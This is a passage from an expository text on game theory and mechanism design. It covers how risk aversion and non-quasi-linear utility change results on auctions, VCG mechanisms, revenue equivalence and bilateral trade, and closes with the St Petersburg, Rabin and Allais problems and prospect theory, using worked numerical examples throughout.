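Tullock's game, which Myerson used to discuss risk aversion, shows how much can depend on this. Player 1 chooses C or D, player 2 chooses A or B, and each wins what the other loses.

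| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 5, −5 | −5, 5 |
| **Player 1 chooses D** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In equilibrium, each player randomises so as to leave the other indifferent. If player 2 chooses A with probability *q*, player 1 is indifferent when

5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = −*q* + (1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = ½. The same reasoning for player 2 shows that player 1 chooses C with probability 1/6.

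Now suppose player 1 minds losing 5 dollars as much as a risk-neutral person would mind losing 8, while his other payoffs stay the same. Replacing −5 with −8 on the left-hand side gives *q* = 3/5. Player 2 now chooses A more often, but player 1 still chooses C with probability 1/6, because that probability depends only on player 2's payoffs. So if the economist misjudges player 1's attitude to risk, she will mispredict player 2's behaviour rather than player 1's.

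The first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, is a more practical example. Suppose there are two bidders. Each knows her own value for the object, *v*, but not her rival's. The values are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rival bids some fixed fraction *k* of her own value. A bid of *b* then wins if the rival's value is below *b*/*k*, which has probability *b*/*k* as long as *b* is no higher than *k*, the rival's highest possible bid. A risk-neutral bidder gains *v* − *b* if she wins and nothing if she loses, so she maximises

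(*b*/*k*)(*v* − *b*).

The fraction *k* scales the whole expression without moving its peak, which is at *b* = *v*/2. A bidder who expects her rival to bid half of the rival's value should therefore bid half of her own, and the equilibrium is for both to bid *v*/2. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state this as a theorem in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*. William Vickrey first found the formula in 1961, and EconPort's *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auctions* gives his general version, in which each of *N* bidders bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of her value, or nine tenths when there are ten bidders.

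Now let both bidders be cautious, with utility equal to the square root of their gain. Each maximises

(*b*/*k*)√(*v* − *b*).

Squaring a positive expression doesn't change where it peaks, so we can maximise *b*²(*v* − *b*) instead. Its slope is 2*bv* − 3*b*², which is zero at *b* = 2*v*/3. Again *k* has dropped out, so in equilibrium both bid two thirds of their value.

A bidder with a value of 0.9 therefore bids 0.45 if both bidders are risk neutral and 0.60 if both are cautious. In both equilibria the bidder with the higher value wins, so the bidder with a value of 0.9 has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Cautious bidders bid more to reduce the risk of losing, but because both do so, neither wins more often and the seller collects more.

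To use the second formula, an economist has to know that the utility function is a square root. She cannot learn this from a single bid, since a bid of 0.40 could come from a risk-neutral bidder with a value of 0.80 or from a cautious one with a value of 0.60. EconPort reports a more general formula by James Cox, Vernon Smith and their co-authors for bidders whose utility is their gain raised to a power *r*. Each bids

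(*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *r*) × *v*,

which gives *v*/2 for two bidders when *r* = 1 and 2*v*/3 when *r* = ½.

When bidders differ in *r* and know only how it is distributed, even this formula holds only up to a certain value of *v*. If there are two bidders and *r* can be anything up to 1, the square-root bidder bids two thirds of her value until her value reaches 0.75. Her bid is then 0.50, the most that a risk-neutral bidder ever bids, and above that point she raises it more slowly. Van Boening, Rassenti and Smith (2025) used numerical methods to compute the equilibrium bids for four bidders whose attitudes to risk are random draws. For an even broader class of utility functions, the equilibrium bid has no explicit formula, according to EconPort.

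### Problems that remain with money payoffs

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof requires only that players maximise expected utility, which need not be money, so it also applies to the resentful responder and the cautious bidder.

The guarantee fails for some players who do not maximise any expected value. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, consider players who value a gamble at its average minus its variance, a measure of how widely the results are spread. Such a player may be indifferent between two moves yet dislike tossing a coin between them, because the toss adds variance, so she is unwilling to randomise as an equilibrium would require. They show that with such players, almost no game has an equilibrium in which anyone randomises. Crawford (1990),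 in *Equilibrium without Independence*, proposed instead an equilibrium in the players' beliefs about each other's moves, which exists even when the players won't randomise.

Other games have too many equilibria. Suppose two people each claim a whole number of dollars from a pot of $100. They receive their claims if the total is $100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who claims more gets nothing and one who claims less gets less. There are 101 of these equilibria even if both players want only money. The players may well settle on $50 each because it is the obvious division, even if neither cares about equality.

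Myerson calls such an obvious choice a focal equilibrium and thinks predicting it may take psychology or anthropology. In his example, the police repeatedly arrest the same two suspects. Each time, a suspect who confesses shortens his own jail term by one day and lengthens his partner's by five. In one equilibrium, both always confess. In another, each stays silent as long as the other does. If they are often innocent and both always know whether they are guilty, there is also an equilibrium in which they confess only when guilty. Which equilibrium they play depends on what they expect of each other, and the jail terms do not determine it.

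Finding even one equilibrium can also be hard. As Daskalakis (2017) recounts, he, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. Every problem in PPAD has a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The proofs are about games whose payoffs are already numbers, so stating the payoffs in dollars doesn't help.

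Money payoffs help in one important case, when two risk-neutral players compete for a fixed total of money. The game is then zero-sum, and linear programming, a standard technique, finds an equilibrium quickly even when there are many strategies. Tullock's game is zero-sum in dollars, but it is no longer zero-sum in utility if player 1 minds a loss of 5 as much as a loss of 8. Daskalakis cites a 2014 result by Ruta Mehta that games close to zero-sum can be as hard to solve as any in the class.

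Equilibria in auctions can also be hard to find, even when every bidder only wants the largest expected gain. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2026) reviews proven results on first-price auctions with discrete bids and values. If the bidders' values are correlated, it is NP-hard even to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which means that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist. The rule of bidding half one's value takes a few lines to derive because the bidders in that example are risk neutral and their values are independent and uniform.

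## What becomes possible when payoffs are linear in money?

A risk-neutral bidder who bids half her value is trying to gain *v* − *b*, the object's value to her minus the price. The subtraction treats the object as if it were itself a sum of money. Economists call utility of this kind quasi-linear. If *x* is the outcome and *m* is the money a person receives (a negative number if she pays), her utility is

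*u*(*x*) + *m*.

An extra dollar is then worth the same to her whatever the outcome and however much money she already has.

This assumption is weaker than assuming that people maximise money, because *u*(*x*) can reflect anything a person cares about. Someone who would pay 500 dollars to save a forest she will never visit may have quasi-linear utility, as long as she would still pay exactly 500 after winning a lottery. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, state the condition in terms of choices. If a person is indifferent between two combinations of outcome and money, she stays indifferent when the same sum is added to both. Economists say her choices show no income effects. Kaneko and Wooders regard this as an approximation that works when the payments are small relative to people's incomes, so it is more plausible for buying a kettle than for buying a house.

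Ranking gambles by the average of *u*(*x*) + *m* also requires risk neutrality. Kaneko and Wooders defend this assumption for people who face similar situations repeatedly and can borrow freely. They can even out their gains and losses over time, so only the average matters.

### A group's worth as a single number

Suppose a seller owns an item she has no use for. Ann values it at 60 dollars and Ben at 100. If Ben buys it for 70, the seller gains 70 and he gains 30. If he pays 85, she gains 85 and he gains 15. The total is 100 at any price, and they can divide it as they like by changing the price. The seller and Ben are therefore worth 100 as a group. The seller and Ann are worth 60 together, and all three are worth 100, because only one buyer can have the item. Any group without the seller is worth nothing, and so is the seller alone.

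This is called transferable utility, which means that a payment lowers one person's utility by exactly as much as it raises another's. Only money changes hands, though, and adding up the gains does not imply that a dollar does Ben as much good as it does the seller. Kaneko and Wooders stress that the total describes only which divisions a group can reach.

We can use these totals to find the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by dealing only among its own members. Let the seller, Ann and Ben receive *s*, *a* and *b*, which add up to 100. The seller and Ben can get 100 without Ann, so *s* + *b* must be at least 100, which leaves Ann with nothing. The seller and Ann can get 60 without Ben, and since Ann gets nothing, *s* must be at least 60. So in the core, Ben buys the item for between 60 and 100 dollars. Ann's presence keeps the price from falling below 60, because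 at a price of 55, for example, she could offer the seller 58 and both would be better off.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total differently. The three arrive in a random order, and each receives what he or she adds to the worth of those already present.

| Order of arrival | Seller | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, Ann, Ben | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Seller, Ben, Ann | 0 | 0 | 100 |
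| Ann, seller, Ben | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Ann, Ben, seller | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, seller, Ann | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Ann, seller | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **60** | **10** | **30** |

Ann gets 10 because in one order out of six she arrives when the seller has no other buyer. This division is outside the core, since the seller and Ben together receive only 90 and could have 100 by leaving Ann out. It measures what each person contributes on average, and some economists treat it as fair. Each average is also the amount that person would expect to receive if the players arrived in random order, so it measures how well off that person is only if they are risk neutral.

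Transferable utility is of little use if the rules forbid payments. In an example from Kaneko and Wooders, three people vote on two proposals. The first is worth 10 to voter 1, 10 to voter 2 and nothing to voter 3. The second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If they cannot pay each other, voters 1 and 2 pass the first proposal. If they can, voter 3 may offer voter 2 twelve dollars to change sides, voter 1 may outbid that offer, and the bidding never ends. Voters 1 and 2 can secure 20 together, and voter 3 can secure 15 with either of them. These amounts add up to 50, but each voter belongs to two pairs, so giving every pair what it can secure would take 25. The best proposal is worth only 20 in total, so some pair can always do better by itself and the core is empty.

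### Which markets have transferable utility

In a market, people use money to buy many different goods, so what a dollar is worth to them depends on prices. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found the condition under which utility is nevertheless transferable. It concerns indirect utility, the highest utility a person can reach with an income *y* at prices *p*. Subject to some technical conditions, it must be possible to write each person's indirect utility in what economists call the Gorman polar form,

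*A*(*p*)*y* + *B*(*p*).

The term *B*(*p*) may differ from person to person, but *A*(*p*), the utility that an extra dollar brings, must be the same for everyone.

Some utility functions that are not quasi-linear also meet this condition. Suppose two people each have utility equal to the square root of the product of the quantities of food and other goods they consume. Each spends half their income on food, and their indirect utility is income divided by twice the square root of the product of the two prices. Both buy more food as they get richer, so there are income effects, but a dollar moved from one to the other still transfers utility one for one. If one of them spent only a third of their income on food, the condition would fail, because a rise in food prices would reduce the value of a dollar by different proportions for the two.

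In *Transferable utility and demand functions*, Chiappori and Gugl (2020) extended the condition to households that share goods such as housing. They suggest that the main drawback of assuming transferable utility is that it limits how much group members can differ.

The assumption also has less obvious consequences. Chiappori and Gugl mention one, the Becker–Coase theorem, according to which divorce laws should not affect the divorce rate. Suppose a wife and husband have utilities of 50 each if they stay together, and 60 and 35 if they part. Under a law that requires both to consent, the husband refuses and they stay married. Under a law that lets either leave, the husband can pay the wife 12 to stay, which leaves them with 62 and 38. Both prefer that to parting, so they stay married under this law too.

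If whatever he gives up is worth only half as much to her, he has to give up 20 to raise her from 50 to 60. That leaves him with 30, which is less than the 35 he would have alone. They therefore divorce if the law allows her to leave without his consent, and stay married if it doesn't. The conclusion that the law makes no difference depends on the couple being able to transfer utility one for one.

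### Payments that reward honesty

Quasi-linear utility also lets a group find out what its members want. Voting alone does this badly because people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose nine people choose among A, B and C, and the option with the most votes wins. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, A, C; and two rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. If the two supporters of C vote for B instead, B wins five to four, which they prefer to A winning.

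Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only voting rules under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting are dictatorships, which give one person all the power. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates the theorem to 1973–1975 and the main way around it to 1961–1973, so the way around it was largely in place before Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved the theorem.

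The solution is to add payments, so that an outcome consists of a decision and a payment from each person. Quasi-linear utility rules out most rankings of these outcomes. For example, everyone prefers to pay less for the same decision. The theorem no longer applies, because it requires that people may hold any ranking.

The method is called VCG, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each person reports how much each possible decision is worth to her in dollars, and an organiser picks the decision with the highest total. Each person then pays an amount equal to the loss her participation causes the others, measured by their reports.

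To see why honesty is best, take one person and let *v*(*d*) be her true value for a decision *d*. Let *W*(*d*) be the total value that the others report for it, and let *H* be the highest total they could have had without her. She pays *H* − *W*(*d*), so she ends up with

*v*(*d*) − [*H* − *W*(*d*)] = *v*(*d*) + *W*(*d*) − *H*.

She cannot change *H*, so she wants the decision that maximises *v*(*d*) + *W*(*d*). The organiser picks the decision that maximises her reported value plus *W*(*d*). If she reports her true value, the organiser picks the decision she wants. This holds whether or not the others are honest, because the argument depends only on what they report.

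Suppose three residents are deciding whether to build a playground. It is worth 30 dollars to one and 40 to another, while the third would pay 50 to avoid the noise. The net value is 20 dollars, so they build it.

| Resident's value | Others' total with the playground | Others' best total without this resident | Payment | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
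| −50 | 70 | 70 | 0 | −50 |

The resident who values the playground at 30 pays 10, because without her the other two would have rejected it and avoided a combined loss of 10. If she exaggerated, she would still pay 10. If she reported less than 10, the residents would not build the playground and she would lose her gain of 20. The opponent could block it by claiming a loss of more than 70, but would then have to pay 70 to avoid a loss of 50.

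Two problems remain. The opponent is worse off than if she had never taken part, and the 30 dollars in payments must leave the group. If she expected to receive that money as compensation, she would exaggerate her loss, claiming 65. The residents would still build the playground, but the other two would pay 25 and 35, and she would collect 60 dollars.

In an auction with only one item, VCG is the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the highest losing bid. In *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions*, Malik and Mishra (2020) list four properties that VCG keeps even when bidders can buy any combination of items: bidding honestly is always best, nobody loses by taking part, the auctioneer never pays a bidder, and the outcome is efficient, meaning that no further trade could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. They add that these properties depend critically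 on quasi-linear utility.

### Why different auctions raise the same revenue

In the earlier example, two bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, each bids half their value if they are risk neutral. The higher of the two values is 2/3 on average, so the seller expects 1/3. In a second-price auction, each bids their full value and the winner pays the lower value, which is also 1/3 on average.

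This is an instance of revenue equivalence. Suppose bidders are risk neutral and their values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Then any two auctions bring the seller the same expected revenue if they always give the item to the same bidder and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing from either.

For the proof, let *Q*(*v*) be the chance that a bidder with value *v* wins. Someone with a slightly higher value could copy that bidder's bid, and would then win just as often and pay just as much on average, but gain slightly more from each win. A bidder's expected gain must therefore rise with her value at the rate *Q*(*v*), whatever the form of the auction. With two bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, *Q*(*v*) = *v*, so a bidder with value *v* expects to gain *v*²/2. She has a chance *v* of winning an item worth *v*, so she wins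 *v*² worth of goods on average and must expect to pay the other *v*²/2. This payment averages 1/6 over all values, so the two bidders together pay 1/3 on average.

The argument needs bidders who care only about their average payment. Suppose instead that each bidder's utility is the square root of her gain. In the second-price auction she still bids her full value, and the seller still expects 1/3. In the first-price auction, as before, both bid two thirds of their value, so the seller expects

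2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

For an item worth anything up to 900 dollars, the seller earns an average of 400 dollars from the first-price auction and 300 from the second-price one. The same bidder wins in both. Caution does not raise bids in the second-price auction, because bidding above the item's value to the bidder only adds cases where the bidder wins at a loss.

### When a payment changes what the next item is worth

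These square-root bidders dislike risk, but each would pay the same amount to get the item for certain, however rich she was. This assumption is also doubtful for large purchases. Malik and Mishra give the example of a telephone company bidding for radio spectrum. The more it pays in the auction, the less it can invest in its network, and the less the spectrum is worth to it.

Income effects can make lying profitable under VCG. Suppose a bidder has 100 dollars. Her utility is the money she has left, doubled if she has one unit of a good and tripled if she has two. She would pay up to 50 dollars for one unit, since 2 × 50 = 100. Having paid that, she would pay up to 16.67 more for a second, since 3 × 33.33 = 100. These are her honest bids. Her rival bids 20 dollars for one unit and 10 for a second.

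If two units are for sale and she bids honestly, each bidder wins one. She pays 10, the rival's bid that she displaced, and her utility is 2 × 90 = 180. If she raises her bid for the second unit to 25, she wins both, pays 10 + 20 = 30, and her utility is 3 × 70 = 210. She gains because her honest second bid was based on paying 50 dollars for the first unit, and she paid only 10. With 90 dollars left, she would pay up to 30 for another unit.

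*Overbidding and Inefficiencies in Multi-unit Vickrey Auctions for Normal Goods* (Baisa, 2015) proved this in general for goods that people value more as they get richer. Bidders report their demand for the first unit honestly and tend to overstate it for later ones.

Quasi-linear utility also changes what efficiency means. A sale is efficient whenever the person who values the item most gets it, whatever anyone pays. With income effects, the payments can give people a reason to trade again. *Efficient Ex Post Implementable Auctions and English Auctions for Bidders* (Baisa and Burkett, 2018) shows this for a buyer who holds an auction among suppliers, lowering the price until only one supplier is left.

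Suppose two suppliers each have 10,000 dollars, one unit of the same good and a private signal of its quality. Their utility for money is logarithmic, so an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. In Baisa and Burkett's model, with signals of 0.2 and 0.6 weighted equally, each supplier would need 12,255 dollars to part with her unit if she knew both signals. In an auction where the price falls, the supplier with the more favourable signal drops out at 23,201 dollars, and the other sells at that price. The seller is now richer, so she would pay up to 18,283 dollars for another unit. Her rival would accept 12,255, so both would gain from a further trade.

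Baisa and Burkett prove that if each supplier's valuation depends strongly enough on the other's information, no procurement auction can avoid this problem while also making honesty an equilibrium, keeping participation voluntary and using no subsidies. When the auctioneer is selling, income effects help, because the winner pays less than the most she would have paid, so she feels richer and is even less willing to resell.

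Economists have found other cases in which efficient auctions are still possible. Malik and Mishra consider bidders who regard each bundle of items as either acceptable or unacceptable. A modified VCG mechanism works for these bidders if their willingness to pay rises with wealth, but it can fail once other kinds of bidder are possible. *Efficient multiunit auctions for normal goods* (Baisa, 2020) constructs a suitable auction for two bidders when each one's private information is a single number, and proves that none exists in general when that information has several dimensions. For packages of items, *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (Shinozaki, 2025) replaces the requirement that bidders never gain by lying with a weaker one, roughly that they never obviously gain by it.

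### When bidders cannot afford what they value

A budget limit is an extreme departure from quasi-linear utility. In *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents*, Chawla, Malec and Malekian (2011) define a bidder's utility as value minus payment if the payment is within her budget, and minus infinity if it is not. They point out that most people would value the Kohinoor diamond at millions of dollars, if only because they could resell it, but few could pay even a fraction of that.

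Suppose Ben still values the seller's item at 100 dollars but has only 50. If he reports 100 in a second-price auction, he wins and must pay Ann's bid of 60, which he can't afford. He should report 50, and Ann then buys the item for 50. It is worth 40 dollars more to Ben than to her, but she won't sell it for less than 60 and he has only 50, so they can't trade. If Ben had owned it from the start, Ann couldn't have bought it either, because he values it at more than she does. Both outcomes are efficient, although the item is worth 60 to its owner in one and 100 in the other. This is why, as *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) notes, the sum of values is a poor measure of how well an auction with budget limits has done.

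Ben can solve his problem by bidding his budget when there is one item, but there is no general solution for several units. In *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan proved that no auction without randomisation can always be efficient, make honest bidding the best strategy, keep participation voluntary and never pay bidders. If everyone knows the budgets, however, Lawrence Ausubel's clinching auction has all these properties. As the price rises in that auction, a bidder secures a unit as soon as her rivals' demand no longer covers the whole supply. According to *Assignment Markets with Budget Constraints* (2022), budgets also mean that no mechanism that rewards honesty always ends in a core outcome.

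A budget limit complicates even a sale to a single buyer. Without one, no selling method earns the seller more than naming a price. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which a budget limit makes another method more profitable. Suppose the buyer values an item at $10 with probability 90 per cent and at $1,000 with probability 10 per cent, but never has more than $100 to spend. A price of $10 always sells and brings in $10. A price of $100 sells one time in ten, which also averages $10, and no other affordable price does better.

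The seller could instead offer a choice between the item for 100 dollars and a 10-in-11 chance of it for 9.09 dollars. A buyer with the low value breaks even on average by taking the chance, so he takes it. A buyer with the high value gains 900 dollars on average either way, so she is willing to pay the 100. The seller's average revenue rises to 18.18 dollars. The lottery lets the seller charge a high price to the high-value buyer, who has more to lose by missing out, and still sell to the low-value buyer.

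### A theorem that depends on the assumption

In the examples so far, dropping quasi-linear utility has mostly made good results harder to achieve, but in trade between two people it can make them easier to achieve.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller with private values cannot always trade efficiently. If their values can lie anywhere within overlapping ranges, no arrangement makes trade happen exactly when the buyer values the item more, unless it gives someone a reason to lie about their value, forces someone to take part or uses an outsider's money. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) still presents the theorem as evidence that private information seriously hinders agreements that would benefit both sides.

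VCG payments can require money from outside the trade. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 600 dollars. Efficient trade then creates an average gain of 100 dollars, counting cases without trade as zero. Under VCG, when they trade, the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's. If the seller's value is 200 and the buyer's is 500, the buyer pays 200 and the seller receives 500, so each gains 300, the full gain from trade. On average each gains 100, so together they gain 200 from trade that creates only 100, and an outsider would have to supply the other 100.

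No other scheme can close the gap, for the same reason that different auctions raise the same revenue. If utility is quasi-linear, how often a person trades at each value determines how her expected gain changes with her value. The designer can then only lower everyone's gain by a fixed amount, which would make a buyer with a value of 0 or a seller with a value of 600 refuse to take part.

Garratt and Pycia (2015) found in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility depends on this step. In their simplest example, a person's utility equals her money if she does not have the item and her money times 1 + *θ* if she does, where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. Her utility is linear in money in both cases, but it isn't quasi-linear, because an extra dollar adds more to her utility when she has the item.

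Suppose the seller has 400 dollars and the buyer has 600. They agree to a lottery that gives the item and all 1,000 dollars to the seller with 40 per cent probability, and to the buyer otherwise. Neither has to report anything, so neither can lie. If the seller's *θ* is 0.5, her expected utility is 0.4 × 1.5 × 1,000 = 600, the same as without trading. If the buyer's *θ* is 0.2, his expected utility is 0.6 × 1.2 × 1,000 = 720, compared with 600 without trading.

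The lottery is efficient even though it often gives the item to the person with the lower *θ*. If the seller instead got the item for certain, the buyer would need 720 dollars to be as well off as with the lottery. That would leave the seller with 280 dollars and a utility of only 420.

Garratt and Pycia's main theorem applies to people with ordinary preferences, who dislike risk and would pay more for an item if they were richer. For them, a lottery over who gets the item, with suitable payments, can create gains that do not exist under quasi-linear utility, where the only gain comes from giving the item to whoever values it more. If private information does not affect their utilities too much, these extra gains are generally enough to make efficient trade possible. The closer their utility is to quasi-linear, the smaller that effect must be.

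Garratt and Pycia (2023), in a later version of the paper, add that two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial private information if their attitudes to risk are in line with empirical estimates. Real negotiations may still be inefficient, since buyers and sellers rarely settle the ownership of a house by lottery. But private information alone does not make efficient trade impossible, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also depends on payoffs being linear in money. That assumption is least plausible for valuable assets, where failed negotiations do the most harm.

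Some theorems hold only when the assumption of quasi-linear utility is dropped. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, consider a seller with several different items and more bidders than items, where each bidder can have at most one. They require that honesty is always best, nobody loses by taking part, bidders with identical preferences end up equally well off, the seller sells every item, and no bidder receives money. Many mechanisms meet these requirements under quasi-linear utility, but only one does if bidders may have any kind of income effect. That mechanism charges the lowest prices at which demand matches supply. It is also efficient, although efficiency was not among the requirements. A mechanism has to work for every preference the bidders might have, so allowing more preferences rules out more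 mechanisms. Most of the auctions that seem suitable to a seller who assumes quasi-linear utility would therefore fail to meet the requirements if bidders' willingness to pay depended on their wealth.

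## Do people maximise expected money when they choose alone?

The simplest way to test whether people maximise expected money is to offer a gamble to someone choosing alone. She has no rival to outguess and nobody else's payoff to care about, so if she doesn't choose the option with the highest expected payoff, fairness and strategy cannot be the reason.

### The St Petersburg game

Mathematicians had a counterexample three centuries ago. Someone flips a coin until it comes up heads. The game pays 2 dollars if that happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected payment is

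½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit. A person who maximises expected money would therefore hand over everything she owns for one turn, although she has three chances in four of winning 4 dollars or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713.

Gabriel Cramér answered in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that 20 million coins would please him no more than 10 million. If no prize is worth more than 2²⁴ dollars (about 16.8 million), the game is worth only 25 dollars.

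Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. For someone with no other money, the expected utility of the game is

½ log 2 + ¼ log 4 + ⅛ log 8 + … = 2 log 2 = log 4,

so she likes the game exactly as much as 4 dollars for certain. Someone with 1,000 dollars would pay about 11 dollars to play, and a millionaire about 21.

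Bernoulli no longer treated utility as proportional to money, but he still assigned a single number to each outcome. His logarithm doesn't make the expected utility of every such game finite. Suppose the prizes are 10, 100, 10,000 and 100,000,000 dollars and so on, each the square of the last. Their logarithms double each time the probability halves, so the expected utility is infinite again. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must have an upper limit, as in Cramér's first answer.

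### Why small bets are a harder problem

Bernoulli's idea, which economists call diminishing marginal utility, explains well why people insure their houses. Rabin (2000) showed in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that it doesn't explain caution about small gambles, although economists have long used it for that too.

Many people would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110. Suppose a woman would refuse this bet however wealthy she was. Suppose also that she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth, and that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the last. Then she must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any amount, however large.

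The proof needs only arithmetic. Choose the units so that the last 100 dollars she owns are worth 1. She refuses the bet, so the next 110 dollars are worth at most 1, and the upper 100 of those are worth at most 10/11. Once she is 110 dollars richer, that upper 100 is what she would be risking. She refuses again, so the following 110 dollars are worth at most 10/11, the 110 after that at most (10/11)², and so on. All the money in the world would add no more than

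1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11.

Now consider her losses. The second-last 100 dollars are worth at least 1. If she were 200 dollars poorer she would still refuse the bet, so the 100 dollars she would then be risking are worth at least as much as the 110 just above them, which is at least 1.1. The same step applies every 200 dollars on the way down. Losing 1,000 dollars therefore costs her at least

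2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2,

which is more than any gain can make up for.

A weaker form of Rabin's result holds even if nobody knows what she would refuse if she were very rich. Suppose she turns down an even bet to lose 100 dollars or gain 105 whenever her wealth is below 350,000 dollars, and assume only that her marginal utility never rises above that level of wealth. If she has 340,000 dollars, she must then turn down an even bet to lose 4,000 dollars or gain 635,670.

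Conversely, a utility function that gives sensible answers about large sums implies almost no caution about small ones. With Bernoulli's logarithm, anyone who owns more than 1,100 dollars accepts the bet to lose 100 or gain 110. At stakes of this size, maximising the expected utility of wealth leads to almost the same choices as maximising expected money, so refusing the bet is evidence against both. (Rabin therefore doubts the practice of paying experimental subjects in lottery tickets to make them risk neutral.) The auction examples avoided this problem only because the cautious bidders' utility depended on their gain from the auction instead of their total wealth.

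Paul Samuelson came close to the same conclusion in 1963. A colleague had refused a 50-50 bet to lose 100 dollars or gain 200, but was willing to take a hundred such bets together. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every relevant level of wealth must also refuse the hundred, and he treated the colleague's answer as a mistake. But the hundred bets bring in 5,000 dollars on average, with one chance in 2,300 of losing any money. Rabin adds that, on Samuelson's assumptions, the colleague would also have to refuse a 50-50 bet to lose 200 dollars or gain 20,000, which Rabin regards as absurd. It seems more reasonable to accept the hundred bets and reject expected utility as an account of the colleague's preferences.

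### Allais's choices

Rabin's argument is about utility that depends on wealth. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais had already found a pair of choices that no utility function can explain. The choices can be described using a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn, with prizes in millions.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
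| **B** | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because a 10 per cent chance of 5 million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference means that

*u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.01 *u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0). The second preference gives, after the same kind of subtraction, 0.11 *u*(1) < 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0). Both cannot be true, however *u* curves.

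The table shows the conflict with the independence condition. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a more modest version to students in Israel in 1979. When the choice was between 2,400 pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, 82 per cent took the sure sum. When the choice was between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, 83 per cent took the chance of 2,500.

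### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain such choices. It differs from expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of total wealth. They also weight each value by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself.

In their 1992 version, the value function for the typical subject was

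*v*(*x*) = *x*⁰·⁸⁸ for a gain of *x*, and *v*(−*x*) = −2.25 *x*⁰·⁸⁸ for a loss of *x*.

The 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion. The weighting function for gains was

*w*(*p*) = *p*⁰·⁶¹ / [*p*⁰·⁶¹ + (1 − *p*)⁰·⁶¹]¹·⁶⁴,

with 0.69 in place of 0.61 for losses (and 1.45 in place of 1.64). A 10 per cent chance of a gain then has a weight of about 0.19, and a 90 per cent chance about 0.71. A gamble with a single prize is worth *w*(*p*) × *v*(*x*). These numbers produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern:

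| Gamble | Expected money | Equivalent sure sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of gaining $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 |
| 90% chance of gaining $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 |

The same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance, accepts a poor settlement when she would probably win in court, and gambles to avoid an almost certain loss.

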